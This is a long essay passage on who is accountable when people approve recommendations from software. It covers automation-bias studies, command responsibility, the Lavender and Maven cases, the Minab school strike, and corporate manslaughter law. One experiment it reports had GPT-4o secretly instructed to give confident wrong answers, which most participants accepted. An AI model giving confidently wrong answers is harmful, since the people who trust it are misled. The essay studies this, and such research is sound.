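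Many safety decisions still end with a person approving a program's recommendation. Making that person accountable can prevent accidents only if it leads them to notice the program's mistakes. The main obstacle is automation bias. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) warn in *AI Safety and Automation Bias* that it can weaken people's control over an AI system.

*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes an early experiment. Eighty students performed simplified flying tasks, such as watching gauges and keeping a symbol on a moving target. Half had a computer aid that told them when something needed attention. Of 100 events, the aid failed to mention six and gave a wrong instruction on another six. The students knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges were always right.

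Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events it failed to mention, while students without it missed 0.18. Those with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong instructions, and nearly a quarter of them followed all six. They did so even though they underestimated its accuracy, believing that about 82% of its instructions were correct when the true figure was 94%. Warning people that a machine makes mistakes is evidently not enough to make them check it.

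The aid was still worth having, because students who used it handled about 89 of the 100 events correctly, compared with 84 for those who worked alone. A manager who judged the aided students only by the errors the aid caused would overlook the larger number it prevented.

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick then tested accountability in a similar simulation (*Accountability and Automation Bias*, 2000). They told some students that they would have to justify their overall performance, others the accuracy of their decisions, and others narrower matters, such as how fast they responded. A comparison group had nothing to justify. Students who had to answer for overall performance or accuracy missed fewer events and followed fewer wrong instructions. An employer who mainly questions operators about their speed should not expect the same improvement.

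In a later study, *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 undergraduates tried to tell friend from enemy in a simulation, with an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. The less reliable aid led to more errors only among students who had not been made accountable.

Professional pilots responded differently. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found that imposing accountability on airline pilots in a flight simulator had no significant effect on their performance. Pilots who said they felt accountable did check the automation more. This may be because feeling accountable makes pilots careful, or only because careful pilots tend to feel accountable. Either way, telling trained people that they will have to answer for a decision may add little to the accountability they already feel.

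The experiments were also short, and a researcher was usually present. Wilkins notes in *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure* (2019) that nobody knows how long the effects last. In Wilkins's own test, 20 people who expected an interview after playing a computer game with an automated partner played differently from 20 who expected none. That is weak evidence of how an operator would behave alone on a night shift, months after signing a form.

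### How a screen can take away responsibility

The software's design can undermine accountability. In *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* (2006), Cummings warned that decision aids might weaken users' sense of moral responsibility. In *Don't blame me* (2026), Faas, Uth and colleagues tested a version of this concern on 274 people who supervised a simulated delivery drone.

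Each person watched ten short flights in which something went wrong, such as a failing camera or bad weather. Six possible actions then appeared on the screen, and the person had seven seconds to choose one or reject them all. Depending on the group, a simulated AI either left all six available or greyed some out as unsafe, leaving four, two or one. The correct action remained available in the first nine flights, but in the tenth every action led to a crash.

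Afterwards, people who had only one available action felt less responsible than everyone else. They also felt that they had known less and had done less to cause the crash. Those with two, four or six actions did not differ significantly from each other. The groups rated the developer's responsibility about equally, so the people who felt less responsible did not shift the blame to the developer.

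Faas and colleagues measured how responsible the supervisors felt, not how much anyone else blamed them. An inquiry might well blame the crash on a supervisor who had only one button and never felt in charge.

Cutting the choices from six to two did not significantly improve decisions. Only the group with a single available action made better ones, and that group had no real choice. Its members could refuse to act, but did so in only about 3% of their decisions, since refusing did nothing to save the drone. It is hard to see what the human adds if the program is good enough to justify offering only one action, and a person with no alternative action cannot correct the program if it isn't.

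### Following wrong answers

*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) reports three experiments at the University of Pennsylvania on how people treat an AI's wrong answers. Participants solved seven short problems that most people are tempted to answer incorrectly. Many could consult an AI assistant, OpenAI's GPT-4o. The researchers had secretly instructed it to give the right answer to some problems and the tempting wrong answer to others, always with a confident explanation.

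In the first experiment, with 359 participants, people without the assistant got 45.8% of the problems right. Those who could use it got 71.0% right when it was correct and 31.5% right when it was wrong. People who consulted it accepted its wrong answers about 80% of the time. Having the assistant also made people more confident, although it was wrong on about half the problems.

These figures imply that the assistant would raise people's overall score if it were right more than about 36% of the time. A signer may therefore do better on average by following a reasonably good program than by ignoring it, even if that means accepting its mistakes and possibly approving a recommendation that kills someone.

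The second experiment gave 228 of its 485 participants only 30 seconds for each problem. People followed the assistant's wrong answers about as often with the time limit (72.3%) as without it (74.6%), but they did worse when they rejected those answers. Across the three experiments, people who consulted the assistant when it was wrong still found the right answer about 20% of the time. Under the time limit they did so only 6.2% of the time, and they more often rejected the assistant's answer but gave another wrong one.

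Gupta (2026), in *There is no battlefield exception to human-centered AI*, reports that the odds of accepting a wrong answer rather than overruling it were about three times as high under the limit. This figure is accurate but easy to misreport, because it compares following the wrong answer with overriding it successfully. The odds tripled mainly because successful overrides became rare, and hardly at all because more people followed the wrong answer.

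In the third experiment, some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and learned immediately whether they were right. They still accepted most of the assistant's wrong answers, but rejected them 42.3% of the time, compared with 20.0% for the other participants. Because they received money and feedback together, the experiment cannot show which helped more.

Problems like these differ from safety decisions. The participants had no special training, and the wrong answers were the ones people tend to think of themselves, so an experienced engineer might spot a faulty recommendation about a pump more easily. But the participants needed only the problem itself to find the right answer, whereas the engineer may need to send someone to look at the pump.

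### A signer with seconds to decide

Suppose the program at the chemical plant makes one recommendation a minute, or 480 in an eight-hour shift, and an operator has to approve each one. If a proper check takes five minutes, the operator can check 96 of them, or one in five. If one recommendation in 100 is wrong, there will be about five wrong ones per shift, and an operator who chooses at random which to check will catch about one on average.

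Threatening to punish the operator will not give them time to check more than 96 recommendations in a shift. At best, it will make those checks more careful. It may also lead the operator to reject recommendations without understanding them, and the experiment with the 30-second limit gives little reason to think that hurried rejections are correct. The operator can fairly answer for how they chose those 96 recommendations and how well they checked them. Whoever decided that one person should approve 480 recommendations a shift is accountable for the other 384.

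That manager could slow the program down, hire more operators, or let the program approve routine matters without pretending that a human has reviewed them. The manager also decides what happens when the operator runs out of time. The company loses production if the plant shuts down safely unless the operator approves a recommendation, but workers are in danger if the plant keeps running unless the operator objects.

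Immediate feedback is harder to provide than in the experiment, because most bad approvals cause no accident and nobody learns that they were bad. Airports deal with a similar problem by inserting images of fake weapons into baggage screeners' X-ray pictures and immediately telling the screeners whether they noticed. A plant could insert faulty recommendations in the same way if the system intercepted them before anyone acted on them. If operators missed most of them, the manager would know before an accident that the operators' approval was not a real check.

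## Military commanders and targets proposed by AI

A commander who approves targets proposed by a program has much the same problem as the operator at the chemical plant, except that even a correct approval may kill people. When lawyers ask whether the commander is responsible for a wrong approval, they usually start with command responsibility, the rule that a commander can be guilty of failing to prevent or punish crimes by subordinates.

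### Command responsibility, element by element

The modern doctrine goes back to General Tomoyuki Yamashita, who commanded the Japanese army in the Philippines while its troops killed many thousands of civilians. In 1945 an American military commission convicted him of failing to control those troops, not of ordering the killings, and the US Supreme Court let the verdict stand. Article 28 of the Rome Statute, the treaty that set up the International Criminal Court, contains the best-known current version. To convict a military commander under it, a prosecutor has to prove five things:

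1. Forces under the commander committed a crime that the court can try, such as a war crime.
2. The commander had effective control over them. The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia took this to mean the material ability to prevent or punish their crimes, so a title alone is not enough.
3. The commander knew that they were committing such crimes or were about to, or should have known it in the circumstances.
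4. The commander did not take all necessary and reasonable measures to prevent or stop the crimes, or to report them to the authorities who could prosecute.
5. The crimes resulted from the commander's failure to control the forces properly.

The knowledge test is stricter for officers than for civilians such as defence ministers, who are guilty only if they knew of the crimes or consciously disregarded information that clearly indicated them. Whether a measure is reasonable depends on what the commander could do. The court convicted Jean-Pierre Bemba, a Congolese politician, over murders and rapes by his militia in the Central African Republic. Appeal judges acquitted him in 2018, partly because the trial judges had not properly considered the difficulties of commanding troops in another country.

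Suppose a colonel learns that her soldiers are shooting prisoners and does nothing. A prosecutor could probably prove all five elements. Now suppose an intelligence officer gives her an old map, and she orders a missile strike on a building that they both believe is a barracks but that is now a school. She undoubtedly controls her staff, but the war crime of attacking civilians requires intent. The intelligence officer therefore has not committed it, and there was no crime for the colonel to know about, prevent or punish.

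Under Article 28, a colonel can go to prison for murders of civilians that she should have known her soldiers would commit, but the article does not cover careless targeting, such as an attack on a building that she should have known was a school. This is odd, but every army makes honest mistakes, and officers who risked prison for each one might refuse to fight.

Command responsibility requires a crime by a subordinate. A program that proposes targets cannot commit one, because it has no intentions. If an officer approves a wrong proposal in good faith, no subordinate is guilty either, so the commander cannot be convicted under the doctrine.

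### Feasible precautions

The law of war regulates mistakes through a separate duty to take precautions. Under Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, the people who plan or approve an attack must do everything feasible to check that the target is not civilian, and take all feasible precautions in choosing weapons and methods. The United States never ratified the treaty, but *When Intelligence Fails*, a March 2026 legal analysis published by Just Security, notes that lawyers widely regard these rules as binding on every state. The treaty also requires attackers to presume, in case of doubt, that a school is not in military use.

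"Feasible" means practicable in the circumstances, including the time and resources available. A pilot under fire may have to decide in seconds, but a planner choosing buildings as targets weeks before a war can look at recent photographs. The duty resembles the British requirement to reduce risks to as low as reasonably practicable, but it has no rule about how far the cost of a precaution may exceed its benefit.

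The duty to verify targets is more useful for personal accountability than command responsibility because it applies directly to the people who plan and approve an attack, whether or not anyone committed a crime. Its weakness is enforcement, because a careless failure to verify a target puts the state in breach of the law of war but does not by itself make anyone a war criminal.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

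The Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. The 2023 version requires that these weapons be designed so commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a human in the loop for every strike, and it does not define "appropriate". American officials say the right level depends on the weapon and the circumstances.

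The directive sets firmer rules on who approves a new weapon. Senior officials must review most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before the armed forces use them, though the Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the review when there is an urgent military need. Anyone who authorises, directs or operates such a weapon must use appropriate care and obey the law of war.

These rules cover weapon systems. They don't cover a program that sorts intelligence and suggests targets, because the program doesn't fire weapons and people still choose the coordinates. A cruise missile strike on the wrong building can comply with the directive because people exercised judgement at every stage, even if their judgement was poor.

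### Twenty seconds for each target

Reports about an Israeli program called Lavender show how little human judgement an approval may involve. In April 2024 the magazine +972 published an investigation by Yuval Abraham based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. They said Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants. According to the officers, the army approved its use after a sample check found the program about 90% accurate. One said he had spent about 20 seconds on each target, mostly to confirm that the person was a man.

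The Israeli army disputed this account. It said that Lavender was a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people to attack, and that analysts had to examine each target independently.

If the officers' figures are right, one person would need about 206 hours, or 26 eight-hour days, to review all 37,000 names at that speed. About 3,700 of the names would be wrong. Checking that a target is male catches only the errors in which the program picked a woman, so the review would miss nearly all the others.

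An officer who spent 20 seconds on each name is accountable for that, and an order alone does not excuse it. Whoever approved the program for this use, knowing that it misidentified about one person in ten, is also accountable, as is whoever set the pace, knowing that nobody could find those errors in 20 seconds. Both had far more time to think than the officer did.

### The strike on Minab

On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, Tomahawk cruise missiles struck the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran. Nobody has published a final count of the dead. In March, Prospect's *The US guided missile attack on a school in Minab* (2026) gave a reported toll of at least 175. Amnesty International's *USA/Iran* and Iranian state media both put it at 168.

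More detailed counts are lower. *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026) reports that the town's prosecutor counted 156 dead, 120 of them pupils, and that independent investigators counted 157, including 123 children. A UN fact-finding mission's figures are consistent with these counts. The mission attributed at least 178 deaths to two strikes that day, according to Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*. The other strike killed 22, which leaves at least 156 at the school.

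The building had once been part of a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Between 2013 and 2016, according to Just Security, it was fenced off from the base, three public entrances were opened and the walls were painted in bright colours. The Defense Intelligence Agency, which supplies the Pentagon with information about foreign forces, still listed it as part of the base in 2026.

The Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* gives the most detailed account of what went wrong, drawing on anonymous officials involved in the Pentagon's internal investigation. They said some analysts had noticed the changes and one had recorded them as early as 2019, but in a system not connected to the main intelligence database from which the military chooses targets.

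The site then went into Maven Smart System, software made by Palantir. Maven combines more than 150 kinds of data and helps staff to prepare and coordinate attacks. Work on lists of proposed targets took several minutes, compared with hours in past conflicts. Some people at Central Command, the headquarters that conducted the attack, expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence, though the officials did not know why. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding faults in it, and that there is no evidence that its software was to blame.

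The target therefore seems to have come from a false label that people supplied, not from the program. When the program did not flag the label, they assumed it was correct. This is a form of automation bias in which staff rely on a machine for a check that nobody had instructed it to make.

Central Command also had fewer people to notice the mistake. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had cut the Pentagon's teams for preventing civilian harm by roughly 90%, and Central Command's own team had gone from ten people to one. The team did not review the school, partly because of the cuts and partly because planners had decided not to involve it. Its reviews were routine but not required. The officials could not say whether a review would have caught the error.

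Finally, there was little time to finalise targets because the administration wanted an overwhelming assault. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. But the United States chose when to start the war, so the shortage of time is a weak reason for calling a check of recent photographs unfeasible.

The accounts conflict on the intelligence behind the strike. The officials described an old entry in a database, whereas the UN mission found that American forces had relied on intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site, according to Ynetnews' *UN says US strikes in Iran were war crimes*. If the mission is right, somebody had a recent reason to choose the building and to look at it. Reports also differ on the number and timing of the missiles. The Los Angeles Times reports two. Just Security describes three, the second of which hit a prayer room where the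 principal had gathered children after the first. But a teacher quoted in Common Dreams' *Deep-Dive Investigation Examines Minab School Bombing* remembers two sounds at almost the same moment. If there was a pause, investigators should ask who could have stopped the later missiles.

### Who signed what

Nobody has published the names of the people who approved the target. American targeting doctrine shows which roles had to contribute, and press reports suggest what happened at each stage.

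| Role | What the person should answer for | What reportedly happened |
|---|---|---|
| Keeper of the intelligence database | The site's label is true | The label was about ten years out of date |
| Analyst who noticed the changes | The warning reaches those who need it | The note went into an unconnected system |
| Targeting officer | The site is still a military target | Staff relied on the label without checking it |
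| Military lawyer | The attack is lawful on the facts supplied | The facts supplied were wrong |
| Commander | The decision to attack and the risk to civilians | The approval rested on the earlier steps |
| Civilian-harm adviser | Advice about civilians near the target | Nobody asked for it |

The officials attributed the strike to an accumulation of small failures rather than one catastrophic decision. That may well be accurate, but it also suits the organisation because it gives the public no reason to ask about any individual. Responsibility seems fragmented rather than absent, as with the Nimrod safety case, because each person in the table can fairly be asked about a specific act or omission.

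Requiring one admiral to sign personally for every target would probably not have prevented the strike that killed the children. At five minutes each, 1,000 targets would have taken him 83 hours, or more than ten working days. He would have seen a site labelled as a Revolutionary Guard facility, near other buildings that really did belong to the Guard, and he would probably have signed. His signature would, however, have given an inquiry someone to question.

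A signature from someone lower in the chain of command might have worked better, if it committed the signer to something specific. Suppose a targeting officer had to record the date of the newest image they had examined and attest that it still showed a military site. According to the Los Angeles Times, a commercial satellite image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings. An officer who looked at that image would find it hard to attest that the site was still military. If each check took 15 minutes, 1,000 targets would take 250 hours, or about three days' work for ten people.

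Even this might not have worked. An officer with a quota might copy the date from the file without opening the image, and a false attestation can go undetected for decades. A Tacoma foundry supplied the US Navy with false metallurgy results for 32 years. A second person would need to make random checks. The example also assumes that someone allowed three days for the work.

The analyst who knew about the changes was not among those who approved the strike, and the people who approved it had no easy way to find the analyst's note. Naming more approvers would not have connected the two databases. Someone would have had to be accountable for connecting them, and that person would have had seven years after 2019 to do it.

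Since the strike, Palantir has added an automatic check to Maven that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies. A person familiar with the work told the Los Angeles Times that it has already found some. This suggests that such a check was feasible all along. Whoever accepted Maven for wartime use without one should have to say whether they knew it was missing.

### Recklessness without a reckless person

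In September 2026 the UN mission concluded that there were reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. It found no evidence that the school was used for military purposes and concluded that the building was the intended point of impact. In a passage quoted by Ynetnews, the mission said the United States attacked "while being aware of a substantial risk of striking a civilian object". The mission said this went beyond negligence and was reckless.

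The finding is not legally binding. The White House dismissed the Human Rights Council, which appointed the mission, as unserious, and the State Department said it gave the report no credibility. Rona (2026), a lawyer, wrote in *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission’s Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran* that the mission could have said more to make its case convincing.

In the quoted passage, a country was aware of the risk, but a prosecutor would have to show that a particular person was. The analyst who recorded the changes knew that the building looked different but did not approve the strike, and the officers who approved it may never have seen the analyst's note. Combining one person's knowledge with another's decision may be a fair way to judge a state, but criminal courts do not convict people on that basis.

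An official could have been reckless by approving the target list while knowing that nobody had checked many of its sites for years. That person would have been aware of a serious risk of hitting civilians, even without knowing which target was wrong. Investigators could test this by finding out who had received warnings about the age of the data.

Even then, the law is unsettled. Just Security argued in March that a mistake based on old data falls well short of the intent and knowledge that the Rome Statute requires. Human Rights Watch (2026) set a lower threshold, counting reckless as well as deliberate conduct. The Yugoslavia tribunal supported the lower threshold in 2003, when it held that a reckless attack on civilians could be "wilful". Amnesty International said that the attackers were grossly negligent if they had failed to recognise the school, but that if they knew it was there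 and attacked without precautions, they were reckless and should face investigation for a war crime.

Just Security also said that command responsibility was unlikely to apply, because there was no evidence that anyone had warned the commanders about the label. But it used the conscious disregard test, which Article 28 reserves for civilian superiors. An admiral would face the stricter "should have known" test. The conclusion is still right for an honest mistake, because both tests require a crime by a subordinate.

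If somebody below the commanders had been criminally reckless, the commanders' conduct after the strike would also be relevant, since Article 28 covers a failure to refer crimes for prosecution. The Los Angeles Times reported that some Pentagon staff knew within hours that the United States was responsible. A trial in The Hague is improbable in any case, because neither the United States nor Iran has joined the court, and the United States can veto any attempt by the UN Security Council to refer the case to it.

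American military law offers a more realistic route. Under Article 92 of the Uniform Code of Military Justice, service members commit an offence if they neglect a duty they knew about or should have known about. A prosecutor would have to prove that a particular person had a duty to update or verify the information and culpably failed to do it, but not that anyone meant to hit a school. Just Security calls this the most suitable charge. But it applies only to service members, so it would not cover a civilian database manager, a contractor or the Defense Secretary. It also tends to fall on whoever had the narrowest and best-documented task, who may be quite junior.

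### The unpublished report

The Pentagon began its full investigation in March. Prospect, citing Reuters, described it as a "15-6" investigation, a type that can lead to disciplinary action. The officials who spoke to the Los Angeles Times said it had been nearly complete for several months. Admiral Brad Cooper, who ordered the investigation, also heads the command that carried out the strike. He has promised Congress transparency. In May he told Congress that the school was on an active cruise missile base, which is hard to reconcile with the satellite evidence.

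In October, The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported that Hegseth's advisers intended to hold the report until after the elections at the earliest. By early December, the Pentagon still had not released it, and no discipline over the strike had become public.

The House version of the annual defence bill would require the Pentagon to give the report to the House Armed Services Committee within 30 days of completing it, and the Senate's draft contains similar language. The House deadline is weak because the Pentagon decides when the report is complete. In October an official still described the investigation as ongoing.

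An attempt to hold Hegseth himself to account has stalled. *Ex-top aide urges Hegseth to quit over Iran war as Pentagon unravels*, in the Iranian newspaper Tehran Times, reports that Republican congressman Thomas Massie introduced eight articles of impeachment on 9 November, some of which concerned the dismantling of civilian protections. The House voted 211 to 204 the next day to send them to a committee. Democrats take control of the House in January and could revive them. Impeachment is at least directed at the person who cut the civilian-harm teams, but a vote that also covers several other wars and disputes would do little to establish who was responsible for Minab.

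A separate case shows that an investigation can end without discipline. On 1 March, an Iranian drone killed six American soldiers at a port in Kuwait. Officers said two generals had gone ahead with using the port although they knew it had no defences against drones. The Times of Israel's *US Army probe finds Iranian drone that killed 6 soldiers in Kuwait* reports that the Army's investigation recommended no action against anyone. An official said the investigation was designed to establish the facts, and that an inquiry into wrongdoing would have needed a different approach.

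Agencies responded differently to two earlier mistaken strikes. In 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three people, after the CIA used outdated maps and got the location of its intended target wrong. The agency dismissed one officer and reprimanded six others. After a drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians in August 2021, the Pentagon punished nobody but built up its civilian-harm teams. This may have protected civilians more than dismissing a few officers would have, but it lasted only until Hegseth, a new defence secretary, cut the teams.

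### Whether the gap for mistakes is inevitable

Kevin Jon Heller, a professor of international law, argues in *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2023) that critics of autonomous weapons expect more accountability than the law demands of human soldiers. He points out that soldiers also kill civilians by mistake, and that these mistakes are rarely crimes. By this reasoning, if a tired officer who misreads a map does not go to prison, it is inconsistent to object to a weapon because nobody will be imprisoned when it misclassifies an image.

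Minab partly supports Heller, since the same kind of error destroyed part of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade long before Maven existed. But a false label or a faulty program can put dozens of wrong sites on a target list in minutes, far more than a tired officer who misreads one map. An inquiry can also ask the officer to explain his reasoning, which it cannot do with a program. The accountability gap is also avoidable, unlike mistakes themselves. Many countries imprison drivers and doctors who kill through gross negligence, and they could extend that rule to officers who choose targets if they were willing to accept more caution in war.

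Marta Bo, another international lawyer, has focused on what a person must know to be guilty. Her *Autonomous Weapons and the Responsibility Gap* (2021) examines whether the crime of attacking civilians covers someone who knowingly takes a risk of hitting them. If it does, commanders who use a system that they know often confuses schools with barracks could be guilty without wanting to hit a school, and much of the responsibility gap would close.

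It is hard to say how much risk is criminal. Every commander who fires artillery near a town knows that civilians may die, and the law permits the attack if the expected harm is not excessive. Users of a program with a published error rate would know of the risk every time, even if the program made fewer mistakes than the people it replaced. A rule based on awareness alone might then punish a commander who had read the test results but not one who hadn't.

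### Adapting the law of commanders and accomplices

Scharf and Bazzy would instead adapt command responsibility and accessory liability, which covers people who help others commit crimes. The adapted form of command responsibility would treat an autonomous system somewhat like a subordinate. A commander would be liable for what the system did if they had effective control of it, knew or should have known that it was likely to attack civilians, and did not restrict it or switch it off.

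Applying these duties to a program is attractive because armies already understand them. Supervising, intervening and reporting make sense for a program, and withdrawing it from service is roughly equivalent to punishment. The "should have known" standard would also apply to a commander who never asked for the test results.

But both doctrines make one person liable for a crime that someone else committed, and a program cannot commit a crime. Ohlin ran into the same problem when he considered treating a reckless commander as an accomplice. A court could avoid the problem by asking whether the program's act would have been a crime if a human had done it intentionally. The commander might then be guilty of a war crime because of an intention that nobody had. A new offence of negligently failing to control a weapon, with a lighter sentence, would be more honest. Neither approach would easily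 settle the Minab case, since people chose the target and Maven did not go against anyone's instructions.

### Choosing the program and the area

Commanders cannot examine every strike, so a proposal from August 2026 would hold them accountable for choosing the program and the area where it may operate, rather than for each strike it carries out there. For example, a commander might allow a program to attack vehicles in an empty desert but not in a town. This fits Wood's argument that people can control a system through limits they set beforehand, and commanders would answer for a decision they had time to make.

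Suppose a program labels 99.5% of sites correctly and a commander uses it in an area with 1,000 sites. He can expect about five wrong labels. It is fair to ask him why he accepted that many errors, but not to blame him for failing to predict which labels would be wrong.

The people in those five buildings could reasonably object that somebody should have checked the buildings first. The duty to take precautions applies to each attack, so choosing a suitable area cannot replace checking a particular building when there is time. At Minab the area was suitable in that it contained a real naval base. The commander could have defended both the program and the area, and the children would still have died because of one label. The proposal is therefore more convincing for fast-moving targets, such as incoming missiles or vehicles, than for buildings that have stood in the same place for years.

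### Meaningful human command

In *Meaningful Human Command* (2023), Kate Devitt proposes a more formal way of deciding in advance. She adapts the advance care directive, in which patients record what treatment they want if they can no longer decide for themselves. Under her "advance control directive", commanders would record before an operation what an autonomous system may do in specified circumstances. They could think carefully and take advice beforehand, even if the system later had to act faster than any human could follow.

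The directive would also give an inquiry far more evidence than a log of somebody pressing a button, because it would record what the commander had authorised, on what assumptions and with whose advice.

The medical comparison fails on consent, because a patient accepts risks to her own body, while a commander accepts them for people who have no say and may not know they are in danger. Directives also depend on the facts their authors assume. An instruction to attack only Revolutionary Guard facilities would have been lawful at Minab, and the program would have followed it by proposing the school. The directive would need conditions about evidence, such as a rule that no building may stay on the list unless someone has examined an image from the past month.

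### What states said in November 2026

On 21 November 2026, governments at a UN arms conference in Geneva agreed to start developing international rules for autonomous weapons, after 13 years of discussion. Experts have two years to draft them. According to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026), the conference did not decide whether the rules would be legally binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.

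Presidents Trump and Xi discussed military AI in Shenzhen the same month. Catherine Thorbecke reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) that Trump said the two had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, and that the Chinese account said AI should remain "always under human control". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent went further, saying the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America noted in November that no written statement from the talks contained that agreement.

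None of these statements identifies a person who must answer for a strike. Requiring human involvement would not have changed anything at Minab, where analysts, targeting staff and commanders were all involved.

Earlier talks in Geneva came closer. In 2019 the states in the same UN process endorsed guiding principles, including that "accountability cannot be transferred to machines" and that there must be a "responsible chain of human command and control". The first principle rules out blaming Maven, but the second leaves accountability with the chain of command as a whole. The experts drafting the new rules could go further by requiring each state to record, before an attack, who verified the target, when, and on what evidence.

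## Punishing individuals, organisations or both

English courts long struggled to convict companies of serious crimes, because most serious crimes require a guilty mind. In 1915 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, ruled on a civil case about a cargo lost in a fire. It treated the man who actually ran the shipping company as its "directing mind and will", so that his fault was also the company's. Criminal courts later adopted this idea to attribute a guilty mind to a company.

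The test suited firms run by one person. In 1971 the House of Lords applied it to Tesco, after one of its supermarkets advertised washing powder at a discount but charged a customer the full price because the manager had not checked the shelves. Tesco had hundreds of shops, and the judges thought a shop manager too junior to be the company's directing mind. They overturned its conviction.

The prosecution over the Herald of Free Enterprise failed because of the same rule. The ferry left the Belgian port of Zeebrugge on 6 March 1987 with its bow doors open and capsized, killing 193 people. The sailor who should have closed the doors was asleep, no officer had checked them, and managers ashore had dismissed requests for a warning light on the bridge. A public inquiry found sloppiness at every level of the company. In 1990 the trial judge nevertheless told the jury to acquit the company, because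 prosecutors could not show that any one senior person was guilty and he would not let them add several people's smaller faults together.

In 1994, a small firm became the first English company convicted of manslaughter, after four teenagers drowned on a canoeing trip. Its managing director had ignored warnings, and proving his guilt was enough to prove the company's. In a large company, each layer of managers between the board and the dangerous work made such a conviction harder.

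### The Corporate Manslaughter Act

The Corporate Manslaughter and Corporate Homicide Act 2007 removed the need to find one guilty person. An organisation commits the crime if the way it manages or organises its activities causes a death and amounts to a gross breach of a duty of care it owed to the victim. A breach is gross if the organisation's conduct falls far below what could reasonably be expected. The jury may consider attitudes and habits within the organisation that encouraged the breach, so the ferry company's sloppiness would now count as evidence.

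The current test still partly reflects the old one. The way senior managers run the organisation must be a substantial element in the breach, and this is still easier to prove in a small firm. The first company convicted, in 2011, had eight employees, and most of those convicted since have also been small or medium-sized.

The penalty is an unlimited fine, and a court can also order the organisation to correct the fault and publicise its conviction. Twenty-three fines between 2008 and 2019 averaged about 768 million won ($576,000 at the October 2026 exchange rate), according to the Korean newspaper Kyunghyang Shinmun. The suggested starting point in sentencing guidelines is now £7.5 million for the worst cases at large companies.

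No individual can be guilty under the Act, even as an accomplice, but prosecutors can charge a director with ordinary manslaughter. The Act covers government departments but exempts combat operations, preparation for them and hazardous military training. Prosecutors therefore probably could not use it against the Ministry of Defence over a loss like that of the Nimrod.

### The responsible corporate officer

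American law sometimes takes the opposite approach and convicts an executive who did nothing wrong in the ordinary sense. John Park was president of Acme Markets, a food chain with 36,000 employees and 16 warehouses. In 1970 the Food and Drug Administration told him about unsanitary conditions at a Philadelphia warehouse. It later found rodents in a Baltimore warehouse, wrote to him again in January 1972, and found rodents still there that March.

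Park said he had asked the company's lawyers about the second letter, learned that the manager responsible for Baltimore was dealing with it, and could think of nothing more constructive to do. The company pleaded guilty. A jury convicted Park, and the judge fined him $250.

In 1975 the Supreme Court upheld the conviction by six votes to three. Prosecutors had to prove that Park's position gave him the responsibility and authority to prevent the violation or promptly correct it, and that he had failed to do so. They did not have to prove that he knew about the rodents or meant to break the law. He could have defended himself by showing that he was powerless to prevent the violation.

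This is very close to the principle that delegation does not remove accountability. Park could delegate the cleaning, but the earlier problems in Philadelphia had already given him reason to doubt the system he relied on. The dissenting judges objected that the trial judge had not clearly told the jury to consider whether Park was at fault, for example through negligence.

The doctrine is easier to accept when the punishment is small. In 2015 a judge sentenced two executives of an Iowa egg company, Austin and Peter DeCoster, to three months in prison each after the company's eggs gave thousands of people salmonella. They had pleaded guilty on the basis that they had not known the eggs were contaminated. An appeal court upheld the sentences by two votes to one, though the sentencing judge had also found serious failings in how the DeCosters ran the business.

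### Deepwater Horizon

On 20 April 2010, gas burst from BP's Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico and set fire to the Deepwater Horizon, a drilling rig that BP had hired from Transocean. Eleven men died, and oil flowed into the sea for 87 days.

Hours earlier, the crew had tested whether the cement at the bottom of the well was holding back the gas. Pressure in the drill pipe kept building when it should have stayed at zero. BP's two supervisors on the rig, Robert Kaluza and Donald Vidrine, took part in a long discussion of the reading. After a member of Transocean's crew explained it as a harmless effect and a second pipe showed no flow, they accepted the test as a success.

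In 2012 a grand jury indicted both men on two kinds of manslaughter, with 11 counts of each, and on one pollution charge. A judge threw out one set of 11 counts because the statute, written for ships' officers, covered people who ran a vessel, not people who supervised drilling. Prosecutors dropped the other 11 in December 2015. Vidrine pleaded guilty to the pollution charge, a misdemeanour, and received ten months' probation. Kaluza went to trial on the same charge, and a jury acquitted him in about two hours.

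BP had meanwhile pleaded guilty to 14 crimes and agreed to pay $4 billion. Eleven of the crimes were manslaughter under the same statute for ships' officers, and the company admitted that its supervisors' negligence had caused the deaths. Under American federal law, a company is generally guilty of a crime that any employee commits on the job and at least partly for its benefit, even if no directing mind of the company was at fault. BP was therefore convicted of 11 counts of manslaughter based on the conduct of two supervisors, although neither man was convicted of manslaughter himself.

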